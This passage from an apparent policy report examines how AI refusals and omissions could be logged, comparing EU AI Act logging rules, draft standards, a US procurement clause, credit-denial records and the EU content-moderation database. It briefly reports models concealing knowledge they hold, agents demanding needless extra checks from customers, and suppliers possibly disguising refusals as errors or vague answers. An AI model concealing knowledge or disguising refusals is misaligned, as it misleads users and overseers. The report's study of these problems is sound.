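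This baseline misses whatever the model learned in training. Qiu and colleagues couldn't tell whether R1's 72 irrelevant answers came from its training or from a later filter. If they came from training, no rule fired and the operator had nothing to log. The cause may even be in the training data. Fortune (2026) describes research in which several models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, though their developers may not have intended a slant.

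Comparing a model's answers with and without an intervention comes closest to measuring what the intervention removed. An operator can do this for a hidden instruction by running the same request with and without it. For behaviour that comes from training, the comparison needs another version of the model. Casademunt and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model on general examples of honesty unrelated to the sensitive topics. Over ten answers per question, the original model revealed 26% of the reference facts and the retrained one 73%. The model must already have known the extra facts. But the new training was itself an intervention, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to removing censorship. Training on ordinary chat examples also made the answers more truthful.

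Outsiders can do this only with models they can download and modify, which is why *Seamless Deception* (2026), a study of models that conceal knowledge, argues for giving auditors access to the weights. Without the weights, outsiders can compare different companies' models, but those differ in many ways at once. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* found more refusals, shorter answers and more inaccuracies in Chinese models than in others across 145 political questions. The gap shrank on less sensitive questions, which suggests censorship, but the study warns that it doesn't establish a causal link to regulation. For dangerous requests, the comparison would also require the operator to generate the harmful answer to record what was withheld.

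| Source of the omission | Written policy | Triggered rule | Same model without the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A router picks a weaker model | Detects it if the policy promises a model | Detects it | Detects it |
| A filter deletes a passage | Detects it if the policy covers the content | Detects it | Detects it |
| A standing instruction discourages a topic | Detects it if the policy covers the topic | Misses it unless software flags the affected requests | Detects it over many answers |
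| Training discouraged a topic | Detects it if the policy covers the topic | Misses it | Detects it if a suitable version exists |
| The training data were slanted | Detects it if the policy covers the topic | Misses it | Has nothing to compare |

Comparisons between versions also produce only a rate, which can't show whether a particular user's answer was affected, because models vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a fact appears in 60 of 100 answers without a hidden instruction and in 20 of 100 with it. Of the 80 answers that now lack the fact, about 40 would have lacked it anyway, and nobody can tell which 40. The operator can log the instruction, the dates it applied and the requests it covered, and can publish the drop from 60 to 20 as a regular test result. If it marked all 80 answers as withheld, about half of those entries would be false.

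## What laws and standards require, and how complete mandated records have been

The EU AI Act requires some AI systems to keep logs, but its logging article doesn't mention refusals, blocked outputs or dropped alerts. Whether a company has to record them depends on what the system is for and what could go wrong when it withholds something. Two other mandated records come closer to a suppression record. US lenders keep files on the credit applications they deny, and online platforms in the EU file a public statement each time they restrict a user's content.

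### Which events the EU AI Act covers

The logging duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking or border control. Others are part of products that already need safety approval under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. A general chatbot normally belongs to neither group, so these duties would not have required xAI to log the image requests that Grok refused.

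The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The logging must capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider, the company that put the system on the market, to monitor it after the sale;
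- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to monitor its operation.

Some withheld decisions fit the first purpose. If a hospital's monitoring software drops a warning, the patient may come to harm, so the provider could hardly call the event irrelevant. A provider could more easily argue that an abstention is routine when the case passes to a doctor. Under the article, the provider first makes that judgement. As Zhao points out, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system, so a regulator who suspects a gap has no list of event types to check the log against.

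The article gives specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a camera feed with a watchlist. This is the Act's most detailed logging rule. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the people who verified the results, and the input data "for which the search has led to a match". It doesn't have to contain the input data for searches that found no match. Suppose a wanted person walks past the camera and the software scores the face just below its threshold. The minimum log shows that the system was running but doesn't include the image, so nobody can later check whether the software should have raised an alert. The limit is reasonable, because a log of every face that didn't match would be an archive of innocent passers-by.

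### Who keeps the logs

Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26, reproduced on the European Commission's website, sets the same minimum for deployers. Both periods must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change them. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

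The phrase "under their control" can split the record of a single refusal between two companies. Suppose a bank uses a vendor's system to assess loan applications. The vendor's input filter rejects one application because a sentence in an attached document looks like an attack, and the bank's software records only that no score came back. The vendor must keep its log of the reason, and the bank must keep its log with the applicant's name, but neither article requires the two logs to share an identifier.

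The retention duties also cover only logs that the system has generated. An operator that deletes the log entry for a refusal after a month violates these duties. If the system never wrote the entry, a regulator would have to show that Article 12 required it.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

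| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The right to an explanation of certain decisions based on Annex III systems |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that produce certain sexual images and lack adequate safeguards |
| 2 December 2027 | Logging duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Logging duties for AI in Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

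Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, notes that people affected by a decision have had a right to an explanation since August 2026, but the logs that could support one don't become mandatory until 16 months after that date. The right may also be hard to use in the meantime because the amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. The amendment's explanatory text extends this exemption to copies of the same model sold after that date. A company that sells its first CV-screening package in November 2027 could therefore go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the logging rules. Software rarely stays identical for that long, so the length of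 the exemption will depend largely on which updates regulators treat as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The rules for products also have exceptions. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, and it can then limit requirements, including those in Articles 12 and 19. The logging articles don't apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, which include cars. A self-driving car that held back its braking, as Uber's did in 2018, would be subject to whatever recording rules vehicle law contains. The amendment moved machinery into Section B too, but it requires the Commission to add corresponding AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028.

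### A ban that depends on safeguards

The ban that takes effect in December 2026 is the part of the amendment most relevant to the Grok case. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Images that put someone in a bikini fall outside the second category, so many of the images researchers counted in January would not have violated the ban.

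A provider that didn't intend its system to produce such material violates the ban only if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union's explanatory text lists refusal training, prompt guardrails and filters as examples of safeguards. Under that text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output.

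The ban doesn't require anyone to log refusals, but it gives providers a reason to, because a company under investigation will want to show that its safeguards work. A count of refusals alone would be weak evidence, since the regulator would also need to know how many prohibited images the system produced.

The amendment also strengthens the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. For the systems it supervises, the Office can inspect premises, copy records, order a company to retain data, and seek fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company that knowingly hands over only part of its refusal log therefore risks a fine, but the Office would need outside evidence to discover the omission.

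### Two logging standards, neither in force

Technical standards could supply the list of events that Article 12 lacks. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft on the same subject. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither was finished, though ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for public comment.

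National bodies voted on an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, now refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests that the standard has been published or soon will be. But the page describes a planned German version, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists the document as a final draft. The catalogue entry for the European version, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives a planned publication date of 14 June 2027.

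The catalogue entry for the other standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, gives 30 May 2027, six months before the first logging duties apply. The draft was due to reach the public comment stage in February 2025 but reached it in May 2026, more than 15 months late. Another delay of that length would take it past both the 2027 and 2028 dates. The entry also marks the draft as "not harmonised". Under EU law, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, but following this draft doesn't yet give a company that presumption.

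The public summaries of ISO/IEC 24970 and the European draft standard do not list the events a system must record, so they do not settle whether either standard covers refusals. ISO/IEC 24970 contains requirements and an "information model" for logging events, for use with a risk management system. The European draft offers terms, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector.

Zhao examined another draft, from an IETF working group, on how AI agents obtain permission to act. It requires audit records to be tamper-evident and to contain at least seven fields, including the action the agent requested. But those fields don't include the details that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email, so a log could show that a control stopped an email without showing who it was addressed to. Like the refusal-events draft, this one creates no legal duty.

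Even if a standard listed every event to be logged, someone would still have to compare that list with what the system logs. Companies often check compliance by questionnaire instead. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that reads the answers and identifies gaps under the AI Act. One type of gap is an "event coverage deficit", where the log doesn't capture every mandatory category of event. On 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, the tool agreed fairly well with the two experts who had labelled the gaps. It worked perfectly for retention periods, which only require comparing a stated number with six months.

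The tool never opens a log, however. It flags a gap when words in the answers suggest one, and a later step removes the flag if another answer clearly confirms the company has the capability. A company that wrongly believes its log includes every refusal would give a confident answer and pass. The tool also checks for "mandatory" fields, such as an operator ID and risk flags, that Article 12 doesn't list.

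### The US procurement clause

In March 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other federal agencies, published draft clause 552.239-7001 for AI systems sold through its main purchasing programme. According to *Grok Still Makes Deepfakes. GSA Wants AI Flight Recorders*, a post that promotes a competing approach to logging, suppliers would have to summarise the system's intermediate steps, explain its choice of model and link to its sources. They would also have to report incidents within 72 hours and keep logs and forensic evidence for 90 days. The retention rule is in the same part of the clause as incident reporting, so it may cover only logs connected with an incident.

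The requirement to explain the choice of model could expose some withholding that ordinary logs miss. If a supplier moved an agency's cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, the log would have to include the switch and the reason for it. The clause does not require registering requests before the system decides on them or showing that the log is complete.

Another of its terms would bar suppliers from letting a system refuse a government request on the basis of their own discretionary policies. This could make refusal logs less reliable. An entry that reads "refused under company policy" would be a written admission of breach of contract, so a supplier would have a motive to record the refusal as a technical error, or to let the model give a vague answer that doesn't look like a refusal.

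The clause is not in force. Law firms and trade groups objected to it, and after the comment period closed on 3 April, GSA deferred it from the next update of its standard contract terms to the following one. It was still a draft in mid-April, so its logging terms may change before any supplier has to follow them.

### Denied credit applications

US lenders have kept records of negative decisions for decades. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it denies credit, it must give specific reasons or explain how to get them. For consumer loans, it must keep the application, the information it used and the notice for 25 months, about four times the AI Act's minimum.

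The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act also requires each mortgage lender above a certain size to submit a register with one line per application. The government publishes a version with some details removed. Each line must record whether the lender made the loan, approved it without the applicant accepting, denied it, or closed the file as incomplete, or whether the applicant withdrew. This resembles the rule that every logged attempt has exactly one outcome, and it has the same weakness, because a lender can lower its denial rate without deleting anything by persuading applicants it might deny to withdraw.

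Examiners test the register for accuracy by comparing a sample of its entries with the loan files. Under guidelines that federal regulators issued in 2017, they sample up to 79 entries if the register has between 501 and 100,000. If four or more of the sampled entries have an error in the same field, the examiners can require the lender to correct that field throughout the register and resubmit it. Because the sample comes from the register, this test can't find applications that were left out. To find those, an examiner has to start from the lender's application software or its copies of denial letters.

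Credit bureaus hold a more independent record, because they log an enquiry whenever a lender requests an applicant's credit report, and the lender can't delete the entry. An enquiry with no matching application in the lender's records would need an explanation, though it could be an innocent one, such as a review of an existing customer. The bureau usually logs the enquiry before the lender decides, so its log comes close to the independent gateway that an AI refusal log needs.

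Examiners also use the files to look for discrimination. In a comparative file review, they compare denied applicants from one group with approved applicants from another who had similar or weaker finances, and ask the lender to explain the different outcomes. This requires the files of both approved and denied applicants.

A mandated record can have an entry for every application and still be false, as a case against Bank of America showed. Lenders must ask mortgage applicants about their race, ethnicity and sex, and applicants may decline to answer. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that hundreds of the bank's loan officers had not asked and had instead recorded that applicants chose not to respond. The bank paid a $12 million penalty. The pattern was visible in the data because these officers had reported a 100% non-response rate for at least three months. An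 auditor could look for similar patterns in a refusal log, such as a server that records no refusals for weeks while comparable servers record hundreds.

### Applicants who never apply

None of these tests detects people whom a lender discourages before they apply. If a loan officer tells a caller that the bank doesn't lend in her neighbourhood, or doesn't return her call, the register has no entry for her and the credit bureau has no record of an enquiry.

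Regulation B's official commentary narrows this gap a little. A general question about interest rates is an inquiry, which needs no denial notice. But if the lender assesses the caller's circumstances, decides to turn her down and tells her so, the inquiry becomes an application and she is entitled to a notice. Under the rule, the lender can't avoid a record by refusing early, but the officer who refuses her by phone also decides whether to open a file.

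Regulators have had to infer discouragement from the applications a lender did receive. In redlining cases, where a lender is accused of avoiding certain neighbourhoods, they compare its applications from those areas with those of similar lenders. If competitors get 12% of their applications from mostly Black neighbourhoods and one lender gets 1%, something is probably keeping people away. The comparison can't identify the missing applicants, and the lender can argue that its branches or products explain the difference.

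People stop asking a chatbot about a topic once they learn that it refuses, and some interfaces remove the option to ask, for example by disabling image uploads in one country. Refusals then fall even though the service has become more restrictive. A log of requests will not show this, but comparing the service with similar ones, or with itself before the change, might.

### Reasons that match the decision

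Credit law is also stricter than most logging rules about whether the stated reasons are true. Regulation B requires that they "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor" (quoted in Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, 2026). A 2023 CFPB circular warned lenders that use AI not to pick a reason from the standard checklist unless it reflected the real factors. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the requirement is in the regulation itself and survived the 2026 amendments.

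Guda and colleagues describe a system of AI agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. None of the agent software they used could produce a record of each decision that met the legal standard. Their internal audit found logs of the agents' tool calls that nobody could trace to specific applicants. The agents also kept demanding extra checks from customers who no longer needed them, because an outdated policy was still in the document store. This is the developers' own account of one deployment, but it shows how a log can contain the relevant events and still not be enough to explain an individual decision.

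The cause of an agent's decision can also depend on how an investigator defines "cause". Mahale simulated a simple agent in which one step retrieves information and a later step acts on it. One established method looks for the point at which the outcome became settled, and it identified the final action as the cause in all 60 runs. Another method measures how much each step's own choice changed the outcome, and it identified the retrieval as the cause in 52 of them. Both answers are defensible, so if an agent's decision leads to a loan denial, the record should state which method produced the reason and include the retrieved documents so that someone else can try the other method.

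### The EU's database of content restrictions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to give a user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes the user's content, stops payments for it or suspends the account. Platforms other than small companies must also send the statement, without personal data, to the Transparency Database. The largest platforms began submitting statements in September 2023. The database, from which Brandes drew 25 statements, is the largest public record of withholding by online services.

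Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2025), analysed all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared how the platforms used its fields, then checked the entries against the companies' published moderation reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. For example, X reported no automated decisions in the database, although its own report described automated moderation.

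Discrepancies can arise even when a platform has left nothing out. The researchers found that the database's structure didn't fully suit what platforms had to report, so a company could file an honest entry in an ill-fitting category. The law also exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content (roughly, spam). If a platform's own report counts the spam it removed and the database doesn't, the totals will differ even when both are correct.

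Differences between platforms are just as hard to interpret. Drolsbach and Pröllochs, in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2024), studied 156 million statements from two months and found that TikTok recorded more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. TikTok may moderate far more, X may report far less of what it does, or the two may count differently. The database doesn't record how much content users posted or how much the platforms reviewed, so it can't show which of these explains the gap.

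The earlier concerns about transparency and accountability persisted beyond the launch period. Shahi, Tessa, Trujillo and Cresci, in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025), examined 1.58 billion statements from the eight months around the 2024 European Parliament election. They found no significant change in moderation around the vote, but couldn't tell whether the platforms had changed nothing or had made changes that didn't show in the database. Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect the figures for their own reports under a common EU template, which should remove some of the mismatches caused by different categories.

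These cross-checks can also miss a restriction that the platform's software never recorded, because the platform writes both the statements and the report. None of the three studies estimates what share of restrictions reached the database, because the researchers had no independent list of restrictions.

A single user can sometimes supply the outside evidence. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled against X in a case brought by Danny Mekić. X had made his account harder to find in searches without giving him a proper statement of reasons, and he learned of the restriction because other people noticed it. The ruling doesn't show how often this happens, and X's own records would have been a poor source for that information.

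### What carries over to AI refusals

The error rates in these records don't carry over to AI refusals. A platform's content moderators and a bank's loan officers make different mistakes from a classifier that writes its own log entries, and an AI company might record refusals more consistently than either. The kind of evidence available outside the record is a better basis for comparison:

| Record | What should start an entry | Evidence that the record-keeper doesn't control |
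|---|---|---|
| US credit denials | An application | The applicant's letter, and often a credit bureau's log of the enquiry |
| EU content restrictions | A decision to restrict content | The user's notice, and sometimes a public copy of the post |
| AI refusals | A request, if the operator logs attempts | A user's screenshot, or a business customer's gateway |

Refusals in a private chat have the weakest evidence of the three. A denied borrower has a legal right to reasons and a motive to pursue them, while most people refused by a chatbot just rephrase the question. If a law only copied the EU's database for AI refusals, outsiders could search billions of entries for odd patterns, as researchers have done with the platforms, but they could not tell from the database how many refusals were missing.

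The credit rules suggest a better starting point because lenders must account for every application they receive, not only those they deny. Examiners can then compare outcomes and trace cases from other records. A rule for AI refusals could require an entry for each request on arrival, define when an interaction counts as a request, and give users a reference number to look up later. Such a rule would also need enforcement, because people can fill in a required field falsely, as Bank of America's loan officers did in the mortgage register.
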